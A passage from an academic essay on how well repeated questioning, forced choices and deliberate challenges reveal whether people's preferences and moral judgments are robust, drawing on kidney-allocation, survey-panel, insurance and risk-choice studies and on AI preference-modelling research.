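If the explanation is right, the students' liking for art lasted over time, but for about a third of them it did not survive writing half a page on each poster. It later returned without anyone arguing for it. A researcher who asked only on the day would have concluded that the preference was fragile, while one who asked only a month later might not have noticed that anything had happened.

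One could reply that the students hadn't really reflected. They received no new facts and heard no arguments except their own, and they had little time to notice that those arguments left out what they cared about. Brandt would not have counted this as cognitive psychotherapy, and Rawls required an ability to judge that a student without the words to describe a painting may have lacked. On this view, the experiment shows that poor reflection can mislead people, but it gives little evidence of what they would want after better reflection.

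Wilson and colleagues accept much of this. They stress that they are not criticizing all introspection. Concentrating on a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to disrupt people's attitudes in the same way, and analyzing reasons should do no harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as they probably are for a can opener. They also allow that a longer and deeper analysis might have turned out better.

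However, there is some evidence that more effort of the same kind would not have helped. They mention another experiment, in which people who analyzed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as those who did so once. In the study of college courses, Wilson and Schooler had also asked some students to evaluate every attribute of every course, as a careful adviser might recommend. These students' choices also moved away from expert opinion, though apparently for a different reason. Considering so many attributes made the courses seem more alike.

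So the reply has to address the kind of reflection as well as the amount. Benjamin and colleagues have since studied a more promising kind, in which people reconsider their own conflicting choices. The poster experiment still shows that what people say after thinking about their reasons isn't always closer to what they would want after full reflection. A preference can change in response to reasons that had little to do with why the person held it, and such a change is poor evidence that the preference was not robust.

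Later regret is not always a good guide either. It makes sense for posters, because people hang them to enjoy looking at them. But suppose Denny pictures the lives his $10,000 could save, gives the money to the malaria charity, and three weeks later regrets not buying the piano. His old way of weighing things may have returned, as the students' did. That would not show that he was wrong to give the money away, since his reflection may have shown him something important that he has now stopped thinking about.

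A fairer challenge for the students would have been to live with each poster for a month. That comes closer to the imaginative acquaintance Lewis asked for, and they could have found out how much they liked a Monet without having to explain why.

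## What asking again can measure

A student who lives with a poster for a month learns something about it. Researchers who want to know whether a judgment is stable usually just ask the same question again, without giving any new information. Developers who train AI systems on moral judgments often ask only once and treat the answer as the person's view.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable a single answer is. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features of the patient, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children, and their past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and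 the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, to make the pairs harder to recognize.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, and the results describe these 404. A session took about 22 minutes, and the average gap between sessions was about 45 hours.

Some repeated pairs were much harder than others. In the easiest, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In the hardest, four features favored each patient. For example, one patient had waited nine years for a kidney instead of seven, could work longer hours, had no convictions instead of two, and was of normal weight instead of underweight. The other had four dependents instead of two, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, drank less, and was slightly less likely to reject the organ.

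The researchers define *response stability* as the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more common answer. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the features conflicted more.

These figures make people look steadier than a measure of persistence would. Someone who chooses the same patient on eight occasions out of ten has a response stability of 80 percent. But those ten answers form 45 pairs, of which only 29 match, so two answers taken at random would agree 64 percent of the time. Random answers also score high on this scale. A person who chose by tossing a coin each time would score 62 percent on average over ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

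An earlier, smaller study found similar results over a longer period. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analyzed the answers of 19 people in one and 52 in the other. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair, but 86 to 88 percent when people were divided. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

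Accidental selections explain little of this inconsistency. After each choice in the larger experiment, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back. They went back less than 2 percent of the time on the repeated pairs. Being asked to confirm a choice is a very weak challenge, and participants kept nearly every answer, including many that they contradicted a few days later.

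### Simple rules and slow decisions

People who used simpler rules gave steadier answers. Keswani and colleagues measured simplicity by fitting a statistical model to a person's choices and calculating how the weight was spread over the eight features. If s_k is the share of the weight on feature k, the spread is

entropy = −Σ s_k ln s_k

A person who considers only the years of life gained has an entropy of 0. Someone who weighs two features equally scores 0.69, and someone who weighs four equally scores 1.39. In the paper's regression, each additional point of entropy was associated with response stability about 12 percentage points lower, after accounting for the difficulty of the pair and the time people took. Someone who weighs four features equally would therefore have an expected stability about 8 points lower than someone who weighs two equally.

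A complicated rule could produce less steady answers. Someone who always favors the patient with more years to gain rarely has to hesitate, whereas someone who weighs six features against one another will face many close calls. But unsteady answers could also partly explain why a rule looks complicated. A model fitted to careless or random answers will tend to assign a little weight to every feature, so a person with no rule can appear to have a complicated one.

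Longer deliberation went with slightly less stability. On a scale from each participant's quickest decision to their slowest, expected stability differed by about 8 percentage points between the two ends, and most people's averages were presumably much closer together than the ends of the scale. Boerstler and colleagues found a similar pattern within individual cases. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, while the second would gain 20 years and could work more hours, but was obese. People took 9.1 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer to this pair and 13.7 seconds when they gave the other one.

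This does not show that thinking longer makes people less consistent, because participants probably took a few extra seconds when the choice was close. Neither team told some participants to think longer than others, and people spend more time on questions they find hard. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's other choices to estimate how highly that person would score the two patients, and answers were less stable when the estimated scores were close.

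Some of these close calls may involve no change of view. A person who thinks two patients have equally good claims could pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday while following the same policy. Boerstler and colleagues recognize this, but point out that the patients would not be indifferent. To represent this person properly, a developer would need to record a tie, which participants had no way to report.

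A steady rule may also differ from the one a person would endorse. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked people how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers relied on few features but tended to report that more had mattered. The evidence is thin, since the groups differed on only one of three measures, and only just. But suppose a woman who says that dependents matter learns that they made no difference to any of her 300 choices. She might defend her rule or change it, and her earlier consistency would be little help in predicting which.

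### Fatigue, or a preference taking shape?

People's rules can also change while most of their answers to the repeated pairs stay the same. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared how the models from two sessions would decide 10,000 random pairs. They corrected the agreement for chance and called the result *model stability*. If two models agreed on 85 percent of pairs when chance alone would produce 50 percent, their model stability would be (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Agreement tended to be lower between sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

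They then divided participants at the median of each measure.

| | Models more alike across sessions | Models less alike across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Steadier answers** | 147 people, who began with fairly simple rules and simplified them further | 49 people, who began with more complex rules and also simplified them |
| **Less steady answers** | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used the most features and kept changing the weights |

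Dividing people at the median guarantees that about half will count as unstable on each measure, however consistent everyone is. The numbers in the table therefore don't measure how common instability is. The difference in how the groups developed is more informative.

The people with steadier answers relied increasingly on whichever feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. By the fourth session, people may have been tired of reading about kidney patients and looked at only one or two lines. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them through practice, as in the stroller example. A developer should prefer the early answers if people were tired, and the later ones if they had formed a clearer view.

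People in the less steady groups might still be forming their views, in which case a developer should keep asking and use their eventual answers. Or they might think such a serious decision deserves attention to every detail. The paper suggests that it would then make sense to use their current answers and show them where they had been inconsistent. The 153 people with the most variable rules decided faster than the 55 whose rules varied less, so carelessness is a plausible explanation for some of them.

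Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right for a given person, and that researchers also need to ask for reasons. Better timing could still help a little, because tiredness from one session should mostly wear off before the next. If a person's rule became simpler during each session but more complex again two days later, that would suggest fatigue. A rule that was still simple from the first question of the next session would suggest a settled preference, or boredom with the whole study.

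Changes in the fitted models may also come from the fitting itself, since 60 choices are not many from which to recover a rule. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly. In the larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on only 88.6 percent of all possible pairs, compared with 79.6 percent for real participants. So more than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions would have occurred even if the person had never changed. The remaining 9 percentage points are evidence of real inconsistency, which could come from either a new rule or careless application of the old one.

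### What unstable answers do to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict people's choices, as a developer might when building a system to help allocate kidneys. One kind of neural network, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only 5 points, but for every group it made more errors than the individual networks.

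Much of this gap is unavoidable. If a man gives his usual answer 85 percent of the time and randomly picks the other patient the rest of the time, even a perfect model of his values will get about 15 percent of his answers wrong. A high error rate may therefore mean that the model has learned his values badly or that his answers are an unreliable guide to them.

A rising error rate is better evidence that something changed, because constant noise would cause as many errors the next day as a week later. For the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. But these people's values may not have changed, since people also become harder to predict when they grow careless. Some training methods give recent answers more weight, which would help with people who are developing a clearer view but make matters worse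 with people who are losing interest.

### Separating noise from change

Two rounds of questions cannot separate random error from real change, because either can make the second answer differ from the first. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third round can separate them under certain assumptions. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied his method to the General Social Survey, which questioned the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010.

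The method relies on the fact that real changes accumulate over time and random errors do not. Each answer is the sum of a true view and an error. The *reliability* of a question, R, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in people's true views. The stability of those views, S, is the correlation between true views in one round and the next. If the rounds are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the three correlations between answers are

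r₀₁ = R × S₀₁

r₁₂ = R × S₁₂

r₀₂ = R × S₀₁ × S₁₂

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves R = (r₀₁ × r₁₂) / r₀₂. Dividing r₀₁ or r₁₂ by R then gives the stability over the corresponding interval.

If the correlation between answers is 0.64 from the first round to the second and again from the second to the third, the cause could be error, change or a mixture of the two. We can distinguish these possibilities by checking how well answers in the first round predict those in the third.

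| Correlation between first and third rounds | Reliability | Stability over each interval | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 | Only error |
| 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Some of each |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Only real change |

Hout and Hastings examined 265 items in this way. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, such as age and religion, but 0.71 for beliefs and values and 0.66 for attitudes. By this method, about a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was therefore error. Questions about abortion and adult sexual behavior had reliabilities between 0.76 and 0.90, while half of the questions about race had a reliability below 0.5.

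These estimates depend on three assumptions that may be false. The first is that errors in different rounds are unrelated. If a woman misreads a question the same way each time, or repeats an answer because she remembers it, the method attributes her consistency to a true view. The second is that reliability stays the same across rounds, which would be false if people became bored. The third is that someone's original view affects their view in the last round only through their view in the middle round. Hout and Hastings suspect that this fails for employment during a recession, since someone who lost a job between 2006 and 2008 was probably more likely to be working in 2010 than someone who had not been working in 2006.

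The results can be absurd when the assumptions fail. Reliability cannot exceed 1, but the estimate for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government was 10. The formula gives this result only if the correlation between answers in 2006 and 2010 was at most 0.1. The correlation was probably this low because the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, so many people who trusted the government in 2006 distrusted it in 2010, and vice versa.

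*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of the third assumption can badly bias the estimates, which can also vary a great deal from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the middle row of the table, an error of 0.05 in the last correlation would change the estimated reliability from 0.80 to 0.73 or 0.89, depending on the direction of the error.

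Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, object that Heise's method assumes each new view becomes the starting point for the next. People might instead have a settled outlook that they depart from briefly and return to. Suppose someone rates a policy 2 out of 10 in one round and 6 in the next. The best guess for the third round is 6 if people update their views, but 4, the average, if both answers were departures from a settled outlook. For 183 items from the same survey, Kiley and Vaisey measured how much more weight the second answer carried than the first in predicting the third. Most of the observed change looked temporary. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among young people, and for public behavior and prominent issues.

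They acknowledge that a short-lived change of mind looks the same as measurement error. This matters for any attempt to find out what people would think after reflection. The man who occasionally feels that eating meat is wrong would show up in the survey as noise, even if he was thinking most clearly on those days.

Asking twice within one session gives another way to estimate error. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Detecting violations of the true and error model*, study a model that distinguishes people's true preferences from the answers they give. If true preferences do not change within a session, two different answers to the same question in that session must involve a mistake. Suppose 10 percent of answers to a kidney question differ within a session and 18 percent differ between sessions. If a share c of people really changed sides between sessions, and mistakes are equally common on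 both occasions, then

0.18 = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c

so c is 0.10. The kidney experiments would suit this approach, since most of them repeated each pair within a session as well as between sessions.

What counts as noise therefore depends on how long the researcher waits before asking again. On this model, a bad mood that lasts all afternoon would be part of a person's true preference if the researcher asks twice in one session, because it affects both answers, but it would be an error in a survey repeated every two years.

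Asking again can also change what people think. A question may prompt someone to form an opinion they did not have, or to repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round affected later answers to at least some of the survey's questions.

### Why agreement does not reveal robustness

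Suppose a researcher has overcome all these problems, so that there is no random error and every changed answer is a real change of mind. The researcher asks a yes-or-no question twice, a month apart. In between, a fraction q of people reconsider the question, and a fraction v of those change their answer. Nobody changes without reconsidering. The share who give the same answer both times is

agreement = 1 − qv

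In a hypothetical town where people rarely think about the question, only a tenth reconsider it during the month, but half of those change their minds, so agreement is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 percent. In a debating club, every member reconsiders the question and only one in twenty changes their answer, so agreement is 1 − 1 × 0.05, which is also 95 percent. The survey results are identical, but if everyone in the town thought about the question as that tenth did, half of them would change their answer.

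Agreement of 95 percent shows only that qv is 0.05. Among those who reconsidered, the fraction who changed their answer could be anywhere from 5 percent, if everyone reconsidered, to 100 percent, if only one person in twenty did. Heise's method does not help, because it removes random error and this example has none.

Asking more often may not help either. If a random tenth of the town reconsiders each month, residents and club members are equally likely to switch each month, like the two people in the earlier example who met challenges at different rates. A long series of surveys would distinguish the two groups if people reconsidered only once and then kept their answer. In that case, after ten months, 67 percent of the town would still give their original answer, compared with 95 percent of the club. But the researcher would have to know that people reconsider only once to draw any conclusion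 from this difference.

Even with a good estimate of q, the half who changed their minds could lead us to overestimate how many others would. The people in the town who reconsidered may have been the ones who already had doubts, and the rest might be much harder to persuade.

### Forcing a choice

Economists face a similar problem in explaining why customers keep buying the same thing. *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* reports that 82 percent of people who returned to California's public insurance marketplace between 2015 and 2018 chose the same plan as the year before. They may have stayed because they liked their plans, because comparing plans takes time and effort, or because they could renew automatically, as about 60 percent of households could from 2016.

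Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, could separate the two explanations because a large firm had changed the health plans it offered. In the year of the change, employees had to choose a plan from the new list. In later years, anyone who did nothing kept their current plan, even though prices had changed. The forced choices gave evidence of how employees valued cost and protection against risk. Handel compared the plans that these tastes would lead them to choose at the new prices with the plans they actually kept, and found substantial inertia.

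In the earlier formula, requiring a choice makes q close to 1 for a year. Suppose the forced choices imply that half of the employees in a plan would leave it after a price rise, but only 5 percent do. If the other 45 percent would also have left had they compared the plans again, then only about a tenth of employees compared them. Without the year of forced choice, one might have concluded that 95 percent of the employees still preferred the plan.

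Handel also asked what would happen if employers nudged people to reconsider. Individual employees would choose better plans, but their choices together would substantially worsen adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical costs gather in the most generous plans and drive up their price.

His method assumes that tastes stay roughly the same from the forced choice to the later years, apart from changes in health and prices that the model can account for. Economists also use "inertia" to mean more than a lack of reconsideration. The term can include an employee who reconsiders her plan, knows that another would save her $50, and stays, perhaps rightly, because she doesn't think the saving is worth an evening of paperwork.

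The kidney experiments had no default, since participants had to choose a patient every time. This rules out inertia like that of leaving a form unopened, but participants still may not have reconsidered their values. A participant could apply the same rule to 300 pairs without once asking whether a patient's past crimes should count. Researchers would have to ask him that question to find out whether he would keep his rule after considering it.

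## What deliberate challenges can measure

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make choices about saving for retirement, showed them where their choices conflicted, and asked whether they wanted to change any. Everyone with a conflict saw it, so the researchers did not have to guess how many people had reconsidered, as they would with a repeated survey. They hoped the revised choices would be closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, the kind of preference that Railton, Lewis and Smith have in mind.

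### The same choice in seven formats

The students imagined that each amount on the screen was all they would have to spend each year from the age of 65. Every choice came from a single decision tree. At 35, a person chose either a safe investment or a risky one. The risky one had an even chance of going well or badly by the age of 50, when the person again chose between a safe option and a risky one. In one version, the safe investment at 35 paid $100,000 a year. Someone who took the risk and did well could then take $150,000 or gamble on getting either $225,000 or $108,000. Someone who did badly could take $72,000 or gamble on getting either $108,000 or $52,000.

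The students made 37 choices between parts of this tree or between complete plans, in seven formats. One plan, for example, is to take the risk at 35 and gamble again at 50 only if the first gamble goes badly. One format showed this plan as two gambles in a row. Another gave only the final odds, a 50 percent chance of $150,000 and a 25 percent chance each of $108,000 and $52,000. Under the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice under risk, the format should make no difference. But when students compared the same two plans in both of these formats, their choices conflicted 26 percent of the time.

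For each conflict, students saw both choices on a screen and said whether the situations were different enough that it made sense to choose differently. Those who thought the choices should match could then keep one and change the other, leave both alone, or reverse both. Some conflicts were circular, as when a student preferred one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For these, students could rank the plans or decline to. Students went through their conflicts twice in the session, and the second time included any new ones their revisions had created. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and did everything again, most of them with different amounts of money.

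These 237 students revised 46 percent of the conflicting pairs to make them match, and revised 73 percent of the circular conflicts. The table shows conflicts between formats as a percentage of possible conflicts.

| | First choices | End of first session | Start of second session | End of second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six axioms about formats** | 22.4 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| **Two gambles in a row, or only the final odds** | 26.1 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 8.9 |
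| **Choices at 50, with or without a choice at 35** | 13.9 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 14.2 |

About a third of the students had no conflicts left by the end, while 15 percent still had more than five. Some conflicts came back between the sessions, but students still had fewer at the start of the second session than at the start of the first.

The last row, an axiom Benjamin and colleagues call Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, is the exception. (In their introduction, they name a similar axiom as the exception, but conflicts with that one fell from 12.9 to 3.8 percent.) Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices requires a person to choose the same way at 50 whether or not they turned down a safe investment at 35. Someone might reasonably reject this, since after giving up a guaranteed $100,000 she might be anxious not to lose any more, or might feel that she has already decided to be a gambler.

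Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest that some people may hold such preferences even after reflection. They tested a simple model in which giving up the safe income makes people take more risks, but about as many choices moved towards caution as towards risk. But conflicts with one axiom could remain common even if hardly anyone objected to it, because a student who changes one choice to match a second can bring the first into conflict with a third.

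### Did the students just want to look consistent?

A student who sees two conflicting choices on a screen may assume that the experimenter wants them to match. To check for this, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs that already matched, which made up about half of the pairs they reviewed. Students changed only 1.9 percent of these, so being asked to reconsider was rarely enough by itself to make them change their choices. But this control can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left a matching pair alone.

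As further precautions, the researchers always let students keep a conflict and used axioms simple enough that nobody had to argue for them. When students explained their revisions, fewer than 1 percent said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit this. Benjamin and colleagues also found two flaws in their design. The screen said that a student had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, which hints at a mistake, and the same option had the same letters in every format. They suggest that future experiments let people change a revised choice back.

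Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence, because students who only wanted to get rid of conflicts might well have settled on a different consistent set of choices each time. The students' revised choices agreed across the sessions 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for their first choices and about 49 percent for random ones. The improvement is small but statistically clear, so reconsidering also seems to have made the choices slightly more persistent.

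Much of this may have come from correcting careless answers. If a student usually prefers the safer plan but clicks on the riskier one by mistake, comparing the two answers gives her a chance to fix it. Assuming that everyone follows a standard formula for attitudes to risk, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance of random errors fell by about 70 percent, with no clear change in the students' average willingness to take risks. This is useful, but it does not show what the students would want after hearing arguments that were new to them.

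The students said that 46 percent of their revisions corrected an initial mistake, and that they made another 38 percent because answering the questions had changed what they wanted. In the latter cases, the experiment may have created a preference instead of uncovering one, which is a risk with any deliberate challenge.

### Letting the rule give way

Unlike the Cornell students, participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) saw axioms stated as general rules. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first said which rules they wanted to follow. One rule was that if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when only one of the other two remains. With real money at stake, participants could let the rule make such a choice for them or choose for themselves. They also considered an opposite version of each rule, which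 here would make them switch to the other option. On average, about 85 percent of participants adopted each of the six standard rules, and 11 percent adopted each opposite.

Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Each time, the researchers showed them the rule beside their choices and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. This procedure is closer to Rawls's method than the Cornell experiment was, because participants could revise either the principle or the judgment.

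| | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard rules** | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| **Opposite rules** | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The opposite rules did not do as well as the standard ones, so participants were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

An online version with 500 people had less encouraging results. It tested only the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles should not change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. People who had adopted the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts and dropped it in 24 percent, compared with 31 and 22 percent for people who had adopted its opposite. Revising choices to fit independence is therefore poor evidence that someone saw its merits, since people revised their choices to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and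 Rehbeck attribute the weaker results partly to careless answers online. But they also found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices, while those who did badly tended to change their choices.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and repeated the experiment for the rule about picking from three options, with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules. But of the six rules, they found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for this one and for transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

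If so, a person can keep a judgment through a challenge because they did not understand the challenge. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises another possibility, that people consider their violations rational and keep them on purpose. Expected utility theory may then be the wrong standard for judging them. The 37 percent of conflicts that people left alone could include both misunderstandings and deliberate violations.

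### Changing the facts of the case

Comparing a rule with its opposite is a rough test of responsiveness to reasons, because a good reason to revise should have more effect than a bad one. A more direct test is to change the facts and check that the answer changes with relevant facts but not with irrelevant ones.

Suppose a man in a study chooses to give a kidney to the first of two patients because she would gain 15 years of life and the other only 10. The researcher later presents the case again with those numbers reversed. On another occasion, the researcher keeps the original numbers but moves the first patient to the other side of the screen. The man's choice could change in both versions, in neither, only when the numbers are reversed, or only when the patient is moved.

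| | Moving the patient changes his answer | Moving the patient makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversing the years changes his answer** | He is easily swayed, or is answering carelessly. | He is responding to reasons. |
| **Reversing the years makes no difference** | He is responding to the wrong thing. | He is entrenched, or has not read the numbers. |

One trial of each kind would prove little, since people often change their answers to hard kidney questions even when the case is the same. The researcher needs many cases, including some exact repeats. If the man's answers change 10 percent of the time on exact repeats, 12 percent when an irrelevant fact changes and 60 percent when a relevant one does, he is responding mainly to what matters. If the last two figures are instead 55 and 60 percent, his answers change almost as often for irrelevant facts as for relevant ones.

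The altered facts can be imaginary, so the test is useful for judgments that should survive every real challenge. The woman who wants the truth from her doctors may be right to reject every argument for kind lies. But her answer to an imaginary case, for example one in which the news would stop her heart, can still show that she isn't merely stubborn.

Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much they should change the answer. Few people would say that the side of the screen should matter, but people disagree about whether a patient's past crimes should. The researcher could ask the man beforehand which facts he considers relevant and how much weight they deserve, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they accepted. The test would then show whether he responds to what he regards as reasons, so he could pass even if he regarded a patient's race as one.

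### Predicting what people would say after longer thought

Challenging people properly is slow, and the Cornell students spent about an hour on each session. Researchers could save much of this time if a computer could predict from a person's quick answer what they would say after thinking longer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), collecting about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two kinds of question.

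Some questions called for rough estimates, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. People had 15 seconds to give the probability that the answer was yes, then another minute and a further three minutes to revise it if they wished. The other questions were about whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. For these, people had 30 seconds, then 90 more, then another six minutes, and could search the web.

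The slow judgments were more accurate on average, but the difference was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People who were confident at first were less likely to change their answers. Some of the "slow" judgments may not have been slow, since participants could stop whenever they liked.

The researchers then trained several programs to predict the slow judgments and measured each program's error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities. Always predicting 50 percent gave an error of 0.138 on the estimation questions. The best program reduced this to 0.098, and a program that saw very few slow judgments in training still had an error of 0.112. The corresponding figures for the political statements were 0.137, 0.123 and 0.127, so the programs learned little about those.

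The program that did best with the full data relied on other people's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. It therefore could not make useful predictions for a question that nobody had answered. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were poorly suited to testing such programs, and recommended harder tasks and far more answers from each person. Ought, the research organization that ran the project with them, lists the app for collecting judgments as discontinued on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

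The researchers knew the right answers to the factual questions, so they could check that extra time had improved people's judgments. No one can check a slow judgment about who should get a kidney against a known answer.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a chatbot to prompt people to reflect. Twenty-one participants judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple computer world was behaving respectfully, and nine judged dilemmas for a driverless car. After a participant commented on a few examples, the chatbot guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others, and asked why these did or did not matter. A language model then used the conversation to predict the participant's judgments of 50 scenarios. Its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version without the reflective dialogue.

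This is promising, but all the participants judged the 50 scenarios after talking to the chatbot. The conversation may have revealed views they already held, or it may have created the views that the model then predicted. A group that judged the scenarios without talking to the chatbot first would help distinguish these explanations.

In *CAMEL* (2026), a reward model does the reflecting. The model judges which of two AI responses people would prefer, giving a quick verdict and then reasoning further if its confidence is low. Because its training rewards matching ordinary human labels, the extra reasoning should help it predict what people usually say, which may differ from what they would say if they thought for longer themselves.

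Challenges can also come from ordinary life. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a conversation with an AI system soon after it ended, and again when the extension detected a related event, such as an email confirming a trip they had discussed. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations and follow-up ratings for 71 of them. When ratings of trust changed, they mostly fell. Participants said they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, so the change wasn't just due to time passing. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the study recorded people reconsidering for reasons of their own, which is hard to arrange in a laboratory.

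### A hundred challenges without a reversal

Suppose a researcher draws 100 challenges at random from a large pool, and a person keeps the same judgment through all of them. If a share p of the pool would overturn the judgment, and the challenges do not affect one another, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

When p is 0.03, the chance of seeing no reversals is 4.8 percent, and higher rates make it even smaller. A researcher who sees none can therefore be 95 percent confident that the reversal rate is no higher than about 3 percent. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of challenges, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 challenges with no reversals.

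The limit applies only to the pool the researcher drew from. The commuter might stay loyal to his brand of painkiller through a hundred remarks about its packaging, advertising and price, then switch as soon as he learns that the cheaper packet contains the same drug. Drawing more remarks would not reveal this if the pool didn't include that fact.

Even if the set of challenges includes the decisive fact, the researcher may miss it. Suppose it is the only one of 1,000 challenges that would change the commuter's mind. His judgment is then not robust, because robustness requires surviving every challenge in the set. But the reversal rate is only 0.1 percent, and a random sample of 100 will omit the fact nine times in ten. The researcher would probably find it sooner by looking for the strongest challenges instead of drawing them at random. If that search fails, though, the formula no longer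 gives a limit, and the researcher may simply have searched badly. In McGuire's 1961 experiment, for example, students resisted objections they had just seen answered but gave way to new ones. In his earlier experiments, where the attack came days later, seeing some objections answered also helped students resist new ones.

It is also hard to keep 100 challenges to the same person from affecting one another. Someone may reuse an earlier reply, or feel committed to an answer after defending it forty times. Early arguments can change how convincing later ones seem. People also get tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which participants paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last. The researcher could avoid these problems by giving one challenge each to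 100 people, but the limit would then describe the group as a whole, and a few members could still be very easy to persuade.

The result also depends on who presents the challenge and how. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who discussed the axioms with business executives for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the axioms either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for both sides, and few revised their choices. The studies differed in other ways too, so they don't prove that MacCrimmon's presence made the difference. A more persuasive challenger would not necessarily provide a better test, because the researcher would still need a way to tell insight from manipulation.

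### When has someone finished revising?

A researcher with an endless supply of good challenges would still have to decide when to stop. In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published separate papers about procedures that may change their answer a finite number of times before settling on the right one. Gold later used the idea to study how a learner could work out a language from examples. A person who keeps reconsidering may likewise change their mind again before settling.

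Suppose a woman answers yes or no after each of an endless series of challenges, and an observer wants to know which answer she will settle on. After each challenge, the observer guesses that it will be her latest answer. If she changes her mind only a finite number of times, then after her last change, perhaps at the 40th challenge, every guess is right because her latest answer is also her final one.

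The observer cannot know when this has happened. Suppose the observer declares an answer final once the record looks settled enough, and does so for yes after 60 answers, the last 20 of them yes. A second woman could give the same 60 answers, then switch to no at the 61st challenge and never change again. Her revisions stop too, so the rule should work for her, but the observer has already declared the wrong answer final. The same problem arises with any such rule, however long the observer waits.

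An extra assumption can get around this. If the observer knows that the woman will never revise after the 50th challenge, her answer at that point is final. If the observer knows that she will revise at most three times, her third revision is final, but after only two she might revise again. The model of Beisbart and colleagues provides a limit of this kind, but nobody knows of one for real people.

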